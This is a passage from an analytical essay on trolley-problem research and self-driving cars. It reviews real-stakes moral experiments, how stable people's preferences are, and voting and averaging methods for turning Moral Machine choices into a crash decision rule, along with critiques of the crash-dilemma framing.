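Chance is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. Given the sample sizes, the mouse experiment suggests that real stakes lowered refusals by between 7 and 29 percentage points. If the two tuberculosis groups were about equal in size, that experiment suggests anything from a 4-point fall to a 10-point rise.

The one in ten chance of real consequences does not seem to have been too weak to matter. In another experiment with the same charity, Bénabou and colleagues had people choose between saving a life and taking money for themselves, and a similar chance of real consequences changed behaviour drastically. It is easy to say you would give up money for a stranger, but you have a reason to back down when the money is real. Someone deciding whether to pull the trolley lever loses nothing either way, which removes one of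 the main reasons people act differently from what they say.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the experiments involved different kinds of harm. The mouse experiment threatened to inflict pain on animals in the same room within seconds. In the other two, participants took away a benefit from people on another continent, who would have got nothing without the researchers. Bostyn and Roets stress this difference in discussing the meals, and it applies equally to the tuberculosis patients. They also point to virtual reality studies, where people sacrifice the one more often than they do on paper. Colman and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how bad a distressing act will feel when they imagine it, so more of them can go through with it than expected.

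These explanations are tentative because the experiments also differed in species, country and use of deception. A better test would keep the victims and setting the same and vary only whether participants inflict a harm or withdraw a benefit.

Colman and colleagues also report that people don't always act on their moral judgements. In another experiment with the children's meals, some participants could save five children by dragging a photograph of a single child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge case. Significantly fewer people thought this was permissible than thought clicking a switch was, but there was no significant difference in how many did it. So even a good measure of what people think a car ought to do might not show what they would do at the wheel.

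### One person in six moral conflicts

The tuberculosis trolley was one of six tasks in which Bénabou and colleagues had people choose whether to reach a better result by objectionable means. In four of the other five, participants could not gain or lose money themselves. In the remaining task, they saved their own money by breaking a pointless rule that nobody enforced.

| Task | What people had to do for the better result | Refused | Correlation with refusing in the tuberculosis trolley |
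|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis trolley | Take treatment from one group to save more lives in another | 22% | – |
| Bribe | Give €2 to someone who will donate €20 only if paid | 20% | 0.05 |
| Group donation | Give €2 to a stranger instead of backing a donation that others have already destroyed | 32% | 0.05 |
| Traffic lights | Walk a figure through red lights after being told to stop at them | 37% | 0.03 |
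| Lie | Mislead a stranger, who loses €2, to bring about a €15 donation | 39% | 0.16 |
| Statement | Anonymously declare support for destroying the environment to bring about a €15 donation | 44% | 0.06 |

Trolley choices therefore predicted almost nothing else. The one clear exception was lying, and that link was weak. A correlation of 0.16 means that about 54% of those who refused to pull the lever also refused to lie, compared with 35% of those who pulled it.

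The other tasks barely predicted each other either, with no correlation above 0.19. About 10% of participants never refused, 27% refused once, 50% refused two or three times, and 10% refused four or more times. This is close to the distribution that the refusal rates in the table would produce if each person's six choices were unrelated, which is about 9%, 28%, 55% and 9%.

Confusion doesn't explain this. When the researchers changed the tasks so that the honest or rule-abiding option also gave the better result, between 88% and 96% of a separate group chose it. The main participants were also fairly consistent across other games, where they weighed their own money against other people's. Those who gave more to charity, for example, also tended to trust and repay others more, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.38. Their generosity was almost unrelated to whether they pulled the lever.

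The trolley answers weren't random either. Refusing in the classic train-track version correlated at 0.50 with refusing in the tuberculosis version, although people answered the two a week apart. I estimate from this correlation that about 57% of those who refused in one version also refused in the other, compared with 10% of everyone else.

 Random error in single yes-or-no choices must have weakened all of these correlations, but it would have weakened the 0.50 as well.

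Bénabou and colleagues conclude that people are drawn to both moral principles and resolve the conflict differently in each situation. Although the results count against a general tendency to refuse bad means, they could also reflect settled convictions about particular acts. Someone can firmly believe for years that lying is wrong and that moving a donation is fine. Either way, a researcher who wants to know how people would resolve such conflicts in self-driving cars has to ask about cars, as Bénabou and colleagues point out.

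The participants also filled in several questionnaires that measure general values. People who scored higher on the instrumental harm items of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale were less likely to refuse the sacrifice, with a correlation of −0.29 for the tuberculosis trolley and −0.43 for the classic one. For impartial beneficence, the correlations were −0.12 and −0.21. The paper's text gives −0.43 and −0.21 for the tuberculosis version, but its full correlation table lists them for the classic one. None of the five moral foundations had a correlation larger than 0.06 in either direction with choices in the tuberculosis trolley.

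In the other five tasks, the highest correlation for any questionnaire score was 0.17, between valuing purity and refusing to declare support for destroying the environment. Impartial beneficence correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.22, with the amount people gave to charity. The questionnaires therefore predicted real choices only modestly, and only when their items closely resembled the choice.

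### Shocks for people, twice

Bostyn and a larger team later replaced the mice with human volunteers and made the shocks real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Each participant could let two people receive a painful but safe shock or have a third person receive one instead. Bostyn's essay in the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes participants going over to the third person, making eye contact and pressing a button attached to that person's shoulder.

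Two weeks earlier, participants had answered imagined dilemmas, including a classic trolley case and one about bombing a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten. Those answers predicted the real decision "moderately" according to the research paper, while Bostyn calls the connection "very modest". Either way, the result differs from that of the mouse study, which found no reliable connection. The larger sample probably helped to detect the link, since the mouse study could easily have missed one of this size.

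After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the research, reported that 35% of 438 participants switched. Bostyn adds that a person's first decision did not help predict the second. This is consistent with two thirds of people choosing the same way twice, because if 79% favoured one option in each round and the two decisions were unrelated, a third would switch by chance.

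The reasons people gave suggest that many switched on purpose. Most of them wanted to share out the pain, and one participant described deliberately doing the opposite of what they had done before. People who switch for fairness change their choice without changing their values, because once somebody has suffered, it is fairer to choose a different victim. The rule of alternation that Paulo and colleagues offered in their survey about cars is the same idea. The Moral Machine couldn't detect this because each of its scenes involved new characters with no history.

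Other participants thought two people would bear the pain better because they had each other, or preferred to leave the matter to fate. Neither reason is clearly about saving more people or refusing to do harm. Physical closeness to the possible victims made no significant difference, although *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone who felt physically close.

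### After four or five years

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether people's answers to imagined trolley problems predicted their choices four to five years later, when real money was at stake. The 301 participants had all answered six imagined problems online. In the later study, they saw trolleys heading for bags of money, each of which represented another participant's $1 bonus. Across 15 scenarios with different numbers of bags on the two tracks, they could pull a lever or do nothing. Dickinson then carried out randomly selected decisions, so some participants lost their bonuses, but no one could lose a bonus through their own decision.

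People who had always minimised deaths in the old dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely than others to always minimise the number of bonuses destroyed. People who had once let the trolley kill more people than necessary were 18 points more likely to let it destroy more bonuses than necessary. Dickinson found both results statistically significant, but used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so are easier to pass. The second result would miss the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. It also depends on very few people, because only about 14 of the 301 ever let the trolley destroy more bonuses than necessary.

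Three other measures gave weaker results. The most relevant one used only the scenarios with money on both tracks, where saving some people's bonuses meant destroying someone else's. Earlier choices raised the chance of always saving the larger number by just 7 points, which was only marginally significant even on a one-tailed test. About 87% of participants always saved the larger number in these scenarios, which left little variation to predict. A dollar is also a small loss, and people who would hesitate to kill one person to save five may readily destroy one bonus to save five.

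Dickinson's results about personality agree with the mouse study's. Traits such as psychopathy and sadism had predicted harmful choices in the imagined dilemmas, but not when real money was at stake. If this holds up, some of what psychologists have learned about who makes which trolley choice may apply only to hypothetical dilemmas.

### The same question ten times

People may choose differently in a real case than in an imagined one because of the stakes, or because their answers vary even when the question stays the same. To measure that variation alone, researchers have to repeat the same question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues did this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asking people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time on average,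 and more often when they found the decision difficult.

Wavering this often undermines claims about individuals more than claims about averages. Suppose Moral Machine visitors clicked against their usual preference in 14% of age scenes. Random reversals pull every result towards an even split, and at this rate they would shrink the AMCE to 72% of its true size. The published 0.49 for age would then correspond to an underlying 0.68. The direction of each preference would stay the same, and so would the order of the nine factors if people wavered equally on all of them. But people probably waver more over fitness than over whether to save a human or a dog, so the AMCEs would understate some preferences more than others.

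The problem is worse for a single visitor. Someone who usually spares the young but chooses otherwise 14% of the time would have about a 26% chance of going against that preference at least once in two scenes that pit young against old.

### Five seconds or thirty

The conditions under which people decide can shift their answers in one direction, and averaging does not remove such a shift. In the first of their seven studies, Frank and colleagues showed 807 Americans a car that would either hit one pedestrian or swerve and kill its only passenger. Participants had either five or 30 seconds to choose, and imagined themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer.

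Of the participants given five seconds to decide, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds. Most people in both groups spared the pedestrian, but the preference was considerably stronger under time pressure. Measured like a Moral Machine weight, as the share sparing the pedestrian minus the share sparing the passenger, it would be 0.57 with five seconds and 0.27 with 30, so an engineer who needed an exact weight would get very different values depending on the time limit.

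The effect of time pressure may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers excluded anyone in the hurried group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less, which removed about a quarter of the sample. Naturally quick deciders could therefore stay in the hurried group but not in the unhurried one. If quick and slow deciders have different preferences, some of the gap comes from these exclusions rather than from time pressure.

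Perspective mattered less. People who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, and people who imagined being the pedestrian did so 22.8% of the time. People were more likely to save whichever person they imagined being, but about two thirds of the imagined passengers still chose their own death. They might be less willing to sacrifice themselves if the danger were real.

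In the second study, the car was heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger, and swerving would kill the pedestrian. This setup did not significantly change how often people sacrificed the pedestrian, which suggests that they mainly wanted to protect the pedestrian and cared less about whether the car swerved. The Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues left this question open because swerving always killed pedestrians in its scenarios. The tiny effect of the car's path in the Moral Machine also fits this interpretation.

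### Drawings and animations

The way a scene looks may also affect what people consider important. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, presented traffic scenarios either as simple black-and-white drawings or as colour 3D animations. Participants rated considerations such as physical harm, the vulnerability of the people involved, legality and damage to the car by how relevant they were to what the car should do. Those who saw the animations gave more weight to physical harm and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car.

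Gros and colleagues describe this as a shift towards utilitarianism, in line with the virtual reality studies. But a person can consider physical harm highly relevant and still refuse to injure one pedestrian to save two. The animations also differed from the drawings in movement, colour, depth and background detail, so the experiment can't show which of these changed the responses. The Moral Machine used static pictures, so animation might have changed its weights, but a test of that would have to ask people whom to save.

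## Combining millions of choices into one decision rule

Suppose a self-driving car must hit either a girl crossing against the signal or two elderly men crossing legally. The Moral Machine's AMCEs, which average each feature's effect over all the others, don't determine whom the car should spare, because youth favors the girl while numbers and lawfulness favor the men. A rule for such cases needs a weight for every feature on a common scale and a way to combine the views of people who disagree about the weights.

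Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a single decision rule from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 visitors, whom they call voters. They intended it only for crashes that the car can't avoid by technical means and that the law doesn't settle.

### From clicks to a decision

The system describes the people an outcome would spare with a list of 23 numbers, *x*. The list counts each of the 20 character types, gives the total number of characters, and records whether they are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a matching list of weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's value to that voter, written *β·x*. Because people don't always choose consistently, the model adds a random term:

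U(x) = β·x + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with variance ½

When a voter compares two outcomes, *x* and *z*, the two noise terms have a combined variance of 1, so the probability of choosing *x* is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(3) is 0.999. For each voter, the computer calculates the weights that make that person's actual choices most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of log Φ(β·(x − z)) over all the voter's comparisons, where *x* is the chosen outcome.

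Ideally, the car would then poll all 1.3 million models in every emergency, but it has only a fraction of a second. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore average the voters' weights in advance:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

They prove that, within this kind of model, no other single set of weights gives utilities closer to the average of the voters' utilities. In a crash, the car calculates β̄·x for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest score. If the average weights were 1.0 for a girl, 0.6 for an elderly man and 0.5 for crossing legally, and the other weights made no difference, sparing the girl would score 1.0. Sparing two elderly men who were crossing legally would score 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7, so the car would spare the men.

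### The guarantee and the accuracy figures

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Plurality counts only first places, for example, while the Borda count gives points for every position in a voter's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system largely avoids this problem. On the votes that the averaged model generates, any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will make the option with the highest β̄·x a winner, possibly tied with others. Removing losing options from these votes also never changes which option wins under the Borda count.

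The guarantee covers only the votes that the averaged model generates. The voters' separate models are averaged before that step, so the guarantee doesn't establish that they would elect the same option.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested that step on 3,000 invented dilemmas. They compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count among voters' separate models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This shows that averaging the fitted models leads to nearly the same choices as a vote among them. It doesn't show how often the system predicts human choices, because the fitted models could still describe the voters poorly.

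Moral Machine voters may have made too few choices for their individual weights to be estimated reliably. In a simulation with 20 features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time, rising to 88.2% with 100 comparisons. Moral Machine voters made about 14 comparisons each, from which 23 weights had to be estimated. With so few comparisons, some set of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers perfectly, and doubling those weights will fit even better. No finite set of weights is then the best fit, so the estimate depends on when the software stops searching or how strongly it penalises large values.

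Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few, although they expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. They also cite a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many of the participating donors, recipients, volunteers and staff made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of these participants predicted their individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy. So the method can describe people well if they answer enough questions.

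### Learning about one person from others

Another solution is to use other people's answers to fill the gaps. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assume that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a shared norm:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here *wᵢ* is one person's list of weights and *w_g* is the group norm. Σ_g describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. Someone who weights babies highly probably weights pregnant women highly too, so a choice about one is evidence about the other. The model also replaces the separate character types with 18 features that are more abstract, so a female doctor, for example, counts as both female and a doctor.

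The computer estimates the norm and the individual weights together, which pulls the estimates for unusual individuals towards the group norm. Suppose the norm for some feature is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25 among members, and one person's few clicks alone give an estimated weight of 3, with an error variance of 1. The best estimate averages the two figures in proportion to the inverse of their variances, giving (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.0. With more clicks, the person's own answers would count for more.

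Kim and colleagues trained the model on the first eight choices of up to 128 people and used it to predict each person's other five. It predicted better than three simpler models, including one that fitted every person separately, and it improved as more people joined the sample. Among 1,727 Americans, people also took longer to decide in scenes where the model's estimated chance of swerving was close to 50%.

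This makes better use of 13 clicks, but someone with a minority view will look more conventional than they are until they have answered many questions. A group norm also isn't yet a decision rule. Kim and colleagues left open how to combine people's values into one policy, and suggested using the method of Noothigattu and colleagues.

### One voter against two

Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose three voters weigh some feature at 3, −1 and −1. The average is 1/3, so when everything else is equal the car always spares the side with the feature, although two of the three voters favor sparing the other side.

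Under the fitted models, the first voter would choose the side with the feature 99.9% of the time and the other two would each choose it 16% of the time. Average support is therefore 44%, and the side without the feature would win a vote. But the averaged model gives the side with the feature a probability of Φ(1/3), or 63%, and so selects it. The 98.2% agreement suggests that such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data, but the method does not prevent them.

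One reasonable argument for siding with the first voter is that it maximizes total welfare. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that following the average weights does this when people's utilities are weighted sums of features. If the first voter gains 3 and the other two lose 1 each, the group gains 1 overall, but majority voting would reject that outcome because it ignores how much each person cares.

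This argument works only if the weights measure how much people care, and Moral Machine weights don't. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so the size of a weight depends on how consistently a person chooses. If two voters both want to save the young, but one chooses against them in 14% of otherwise equal scenes and the other in only 1%, their weights for youth would be about 1.1 and 2.3. The more consistent voter would have more than twice the influence on the average, even though the less consistent one might care just as much but find the pictures confusing.

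One remedy is to rescale every voter's list of weights to the same length. With a single feature, the three voters become 1, −1 and −1, the average turns negative, and the majority wins. With many features, a voter who puts a lot of weight on one has less left for the others. Rescaling stops people who click consistently from dominating the average, but it also discards any real differences in how much people have at stake.

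### Features that ought not to count

A weight also can't record the view that a feature should be left out of the decision. Suppose 90 voters give gender a weight of 0 and 10 give women a weight of 1. The average is 0.1. Because the car always picks the higher score, even this small weight makes it save the women whenever the two groups otherwise match.

The 90 may have felt strongly that cars must ignore gender, but their zeros only weaken the effect of the other ten votes. Some of the 90 would have to favour men to cancel it. Anyone who wants cars to ignore gender but saves women when forced to choose, as most people in Bigman and Gray's survey apparently would, gets a positive weight.

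Before the learning starts, someone has to decide which features the system may consider. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of features, which includes gender and profession, is contentious. Gender has no single weight in their system because it is built into the character types. To remove it, a designer would have to give men and women the same weight, then do the same within each pair of male and female doctors, executives and athletes.

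Rachel Freedman and colleagues dealt with this problem directly in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The researchers first asked people which attributes were acceptable grounds for giving a patient priority, and most rejected race. They then asked people to choose between patients who differed on acceptable attributes. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight types of patient.

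Freedman and colleagues used the resulting weights only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. If several plans reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight, so public preferences never reduce the number of transplants.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights come from the chance of choosing one patient over another, which isn't the same as the benefit of treating that patient. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but society doesn't necessarily gain nine times as much from the transplant. The difference matters when weights are added up. With weights of 9, 4 and 1 for three types of patient, treating one patient each of the first and third types scores 10 and beats treating two of the second type, which scores 8. If the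 first weight were 6, the types would rank in the same order, but the second plan would win by 8 to 7.

In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, however, the exact weights made little difference as long as their order stayed the same, so errors in scale are much less worrying for this use. The researchers also said they wouldn't recommend adopting their weights without consulting medical experts, policymakers and people in the exchanges.

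### Minorities under averaging

Even with honest answers and weights of equal length, averaging can treat minorities badly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, imagined a population of two groups whose members agree completely among themselves. One can draw each group's weights as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, the share on which two arrows agree is:

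agreement = (180° − angle) / 180°

When the two groups' arrows are 90° apart, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and at 180° they disagree on every case. The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. The minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The table gives this share for a minority of 30%.

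| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

With averaging, the minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the disagreement grows, so the method works worst when people disagree most.

Feffer and colleagues then let the groups misreport their weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preference exactly. If the groups are 90° apart, for example, a 70% majority would report weights tilted about 25° away from the minority. In any equilibrium, where neither group can do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists if the groups' true preferences are less than about 155° apart.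 Beyond that, at least one group can always do better by changing its report.

The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to answer strategically, since they were judging pictures on a website. The result matters more for a public consultation whose answers would be used to program cars. Real groups are also less uniform than these two groups, although Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem remains when members of a group disagree.

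The alternatives they consider have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie, but in the two-group case the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Adopting the weights of one randomly chosen person is fair on average and gives nobody a reason to lie, but a single random draw would determine the rule for every car.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a fixed rule that does better. Their "angular mean" is the arrow that minimises the sum of squared angles to all voters' arrows, with each group weighted by its size. If a 70% majority and a 30% minority are separated by an angle *θ*, the angular mean lies at the angle *φ* from the majority that minimises 0.7*φ*² + 0.3(*θ* − *φ*)², which is *φ* = 0.3*θ*. The minority therefore wins exactly 30% of the disputes, however far apart the groups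 are. For any number of groups, they proved that each group agrees with the rule on at least its proportional share of comparisons in the long run, again assuming that cases are spread evenly in all directions.

On Moral Machine data, the angular mean and the ordinary average gave almost the same rule, differing by only 0.03°. The 137 voters' arrows were only 21° apart on average, and under both methods even the least satisfied voter agreed with about 81% of the rule's comparisons. But when the researchers kept only the two features on which voters' arrows diverged most, the ordinary average gave the least satisfied voter 0.4 times a fair share, while the angular mean gave 1.9 times. Proportionality still offers little protection to very small groups, because a fair share for one of 137 voters is only 0.7% of comparisons, and that voter disagreed with the angular mean almost 99% of the time.

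The close agreement in the full data is also weaker evidence than it seems. An appendix to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same dataset and identifies its 137 voters as countries. Averaging within each country removes most of the disagreement before the comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who fitted weights to individual participants, found that people in the Moral Machine data disagreed about the direction of their preferences, whereas in kidney allocation they disagreed mostly about strength. Some of that apparent disagreement may be noise, because each person made few choices. Even so, the country data can't show that averaging is safe for minorities within a country.

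### Limits on what a rule can impose

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare several methods of combining preferences. For each method, they measure how much each person gains or loses relative to deciding every case by a coin toss. The example of three voters with weights of 3, −1 and −1 shows how much the choice of method matters, even in a single case.

| Rule | How often the first voter's side wins |
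|---|---|
| Average the raw weights | Always |
| Average the weights after rescaling them to equal length | Never |
| Majority vote | Never |
| Follow a voter drawn at random | One time in three |
| Maximise total welfare, with nobody worse off than under a coin toss | One time in two |

Drawing a voter at random resembles how developers usually train chatbots, which is on comparisons pooled from many human raters, without recording who preferred what. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the resulting model has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. Whoever recruits the raters therefore decides how much influence each group has, perhaps without realising it.

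Random choice and case-by-case voting both remove the incentive to exaggerate, because they depend only on which side each person prefers, not how strongly. They can therefore greatly harm a few people with a lot at stake to satisfy the mild preferences of many.

The last rule in the table sets a minimum, or floor, for each person's welfare. With a single case, the only way to leave nobody worse off than under a coin toss is to toss a coin. If the floor allowed the two opponents to lose up to half of what they could lose at worst, the first voter's side could win three times in four. Many cases allow more compromise, because someone who loses on one feature can win on another. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that imposing floors is equivalent to giving extra weight in an average to people who would otherwise fall below them. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, floors prevented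 the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose.

Dong and colleagues ask which rules a society could accept at all, a more modest question than which rule is best. They propose three reasons for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it imposes disproportionate harm on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable.

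In the simplest version of their minority protection, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and rank it low enough. Larger groups can block more options. If there are 100 possible policies, a united 30% of voters can block the 29 it likes least. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that gives a group more power when fewer people accept the option. The same 30% could then block 42 policies even if everyone else accepted them, and a majority could block anything that all its members found unacceptable.

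The researchers tested these rules on 60 sets of 100 driving policies, using the Moral Machine weights for the 137 countries. In all 60 sets, the simplest minority protection allowed at least one policy that lacked majority support. Every set also contained a policy acceptable to all the voters, so a rule based on selecting clearly better options could narrow the choices considerably. Requiring majority support never violated the basic standard of minority protection in these data, but it did in 37 of 60 sets for kidney allocation.

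These results depend on inferred approvals. Moral Machine participants were never asked which policies they would accept, so Dong and colleagues derived approvals from the fitted weights, for example by counting each voter's highest-ranked policies as acceptable. A voter who thought that no policy should consider social status had no way to say so. The framework could handle such objections well, but only if people were asked about them.

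### Training a driving policy on human judgments

The systems described so far give features explicit weights that anyone can inspect. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, instead trained a neural network to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right in 200 collision scenarios. Human raters saw pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. A second network learned to predict their preferences. Its predictions supplied 70% of the reward used to train the first network, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest.

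The researchers scored the policy by how often it chose the action that killed or injured the fewest pedestrians. The policy trained with human feedback did so in 42.5% of test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, it sacrificed the car's occupants instead of minimising casualties. When the researchers trained the policy only on a reward they designed, its score peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the policy faithfully learned ethics as people practise it.

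The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left, although doing so would have minimised casualties in 100 of the 200 scenarios. People have no obvious reason to accept swerving right but reject swerving left, even though they may well dislike swerving into pedestrians. A policy that always swerved left would have scored about 50%, which is better than this policy did. Mbrice and colleagues report that the network predicting human preferences had overfitted to noise in the ratings, which could explain why the policy never swerved left even if the raters had no moral preference against it.

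There were also only two raters, both from a college population. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that the findings apply to this pair and that a larger group might have averaged out their quirks. Because the raters' preferences are encoded in two neural networks, moral judgments are harder to tell from training errors than they would be with a list of 23 weights.

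## Whether crash dilemmas resemble what vehicles decide

Every rule built from Moral Machine choices assumes that a car will sometimes face something like a Moral Machine scene. Many engineers and philosophers doubt this. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) summarises the transport researcher Noah Goodall's objections that trolley cases offer only two options, treat the outcomes and surroundings as certain, and rarely happen. Other critics add that a car may be unable to tell who is in front of it, and that engineers set how a car drives in general and never decide what it does in a particular crash. These objections are separate, and some weaken the assumption much more than others.

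### Uncertain outcomes

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die with each choice. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 review, quotes the Moral Machine team's admission that it treated both the recognition of the characters and the outcomes as 100% certain. A real car can only estimate both. A pedestrian may jump clear, passengers may survive hitting a wall, and the car's software can't establish with certainty that a collision is unavoidable.

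Taking probabilities into account can reverse the answer to a crash dilemma. Suppose a car is heading for two pedestrians and could swerve towards a third. If the car is certain to kill whoever is in its path, swerving saves more people. But if braking in the lane has a 20% chance of killing both pedestrians, and swerving has a 50% chance of killing the third, the expected number of deaths is 0.4 for braking and 0.5 for swerving. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should then want the car to stay in its lane.

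Swerving makes it harder to stop, because a tyre has limited grip and turning uses some of it. In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 50 km/h has 10 metres left to brake. If full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h. If turning leaves only 80% of that braking force, it hits something at about 29 km/h. Davnall (2019) concludes in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, given how little the car would know. Hölzer (2025) also argues in *Enter Technico* that cars should brake by default rather than take evasive action. Braking was not an option in the Moral Machine's scenarios, because the car's brakes had failed.

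The philosopher Geoff Keeling replies that uncertainty doesn't make dilemmas irrelevant. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the standard model of decisions under risk:

value of an action = Σ (probability of each possible situation × moral value of the action's outcome in that situation)

Weighing a vehicle's options requires multiplying the probability of each outcome by a moral value. Sensors and crash models supply the probabilities. Dilemmas help determine the moral values, for example whether a death the car causes is worse than one it merely allows.

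Keeling is right that better probabilities can't replace moral values, but probabilities and values are harder to separate when people care about how a risk is spread. Exposing one person to a 10% chance of death produces the same 0.1 expected deaths as exposing ten people to a 1% chance each, yet many people might prefer to spread the risk. A dilemma in which each person is certain to live or certain to die can't reveal that preference. Himmelreich similarly suggests that principles for outcomes that are certain may not extend to uncertain ones. For example, a ban on killing one person to save five doesn't determine how small a chance of killing that person would be acceptable.

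### What a car can recognise

Sam Anthony, co-founder of the technology company Perceptive Automata, and the psychologist Julian De Freitas thought a car was unlikely to detect personal details, let alone somebody's profession. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019), they say engineers instead teach cars to track everything around them and to slow down or swerve to avoid hitting anyone.

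This objection matters little for gender, fitness and status, because most people reject those factors when asked for a rule. It matters more for age, which many people do want cars to consider. Suppose a system labels children and adults correctly 90% of the time, and one pedestrian in ten is a child. Among 1,000 pedestrians, it would correctly label 90 of the 100 children but also label 90 of the 900 adults as children, so half of the people it protected as children would be adults.

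Better recognition would weaken this objection, though vehicles have failed at even simple recognition. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on autopilot. The car hit a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky.

The objection hardly affects the structural features. A car can track its own path, and it can usually count people more reliably than it can estimate their ages. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the few preferences that hold up across surveys are for saving more people and for saving people who obey the law, neither of which requires the car to detect anyone's age or profession.

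### How rare the dilemmas are

Anthony and De Freitas point out that there is no evidence of human drivers having to choose instantly between two fatal outcomes. Himmelreich argues that such cases should be rare for machines too, because a trolley case needs both a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose the victim, and these conditions tend to exclude each other. A car travelling slowly enough to choose can often stop, and if it can't, its passengers will probably survive hitting a wall. At speeds high enough to kill its passengers, the car may have no time to choose. If the brakes have failed, other systems may have failed as well.

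This argument does not fully apply to an example in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016). A heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Much of the danger comes from the truck's speed and weight, so the car itself could be going slowly enough to steer. Such a crash is possible, though it must be very unusual.

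Himmelreich doesn't think crash dilemmas can be dismissed just because they are rare. Over enough driving, rare events will happen, and the car will do something in each of them whether or not anyone planned it.

Keeling goes further and argues that dilemmas would be useful even if they never occurred, because an artificial case can isolate one morally relevant feature that also appears in messier cases. Similarly, the ideal gas law assumes particles that take up no space, so no gas fits it exactly, yet it describes real gases well enough to be useful.

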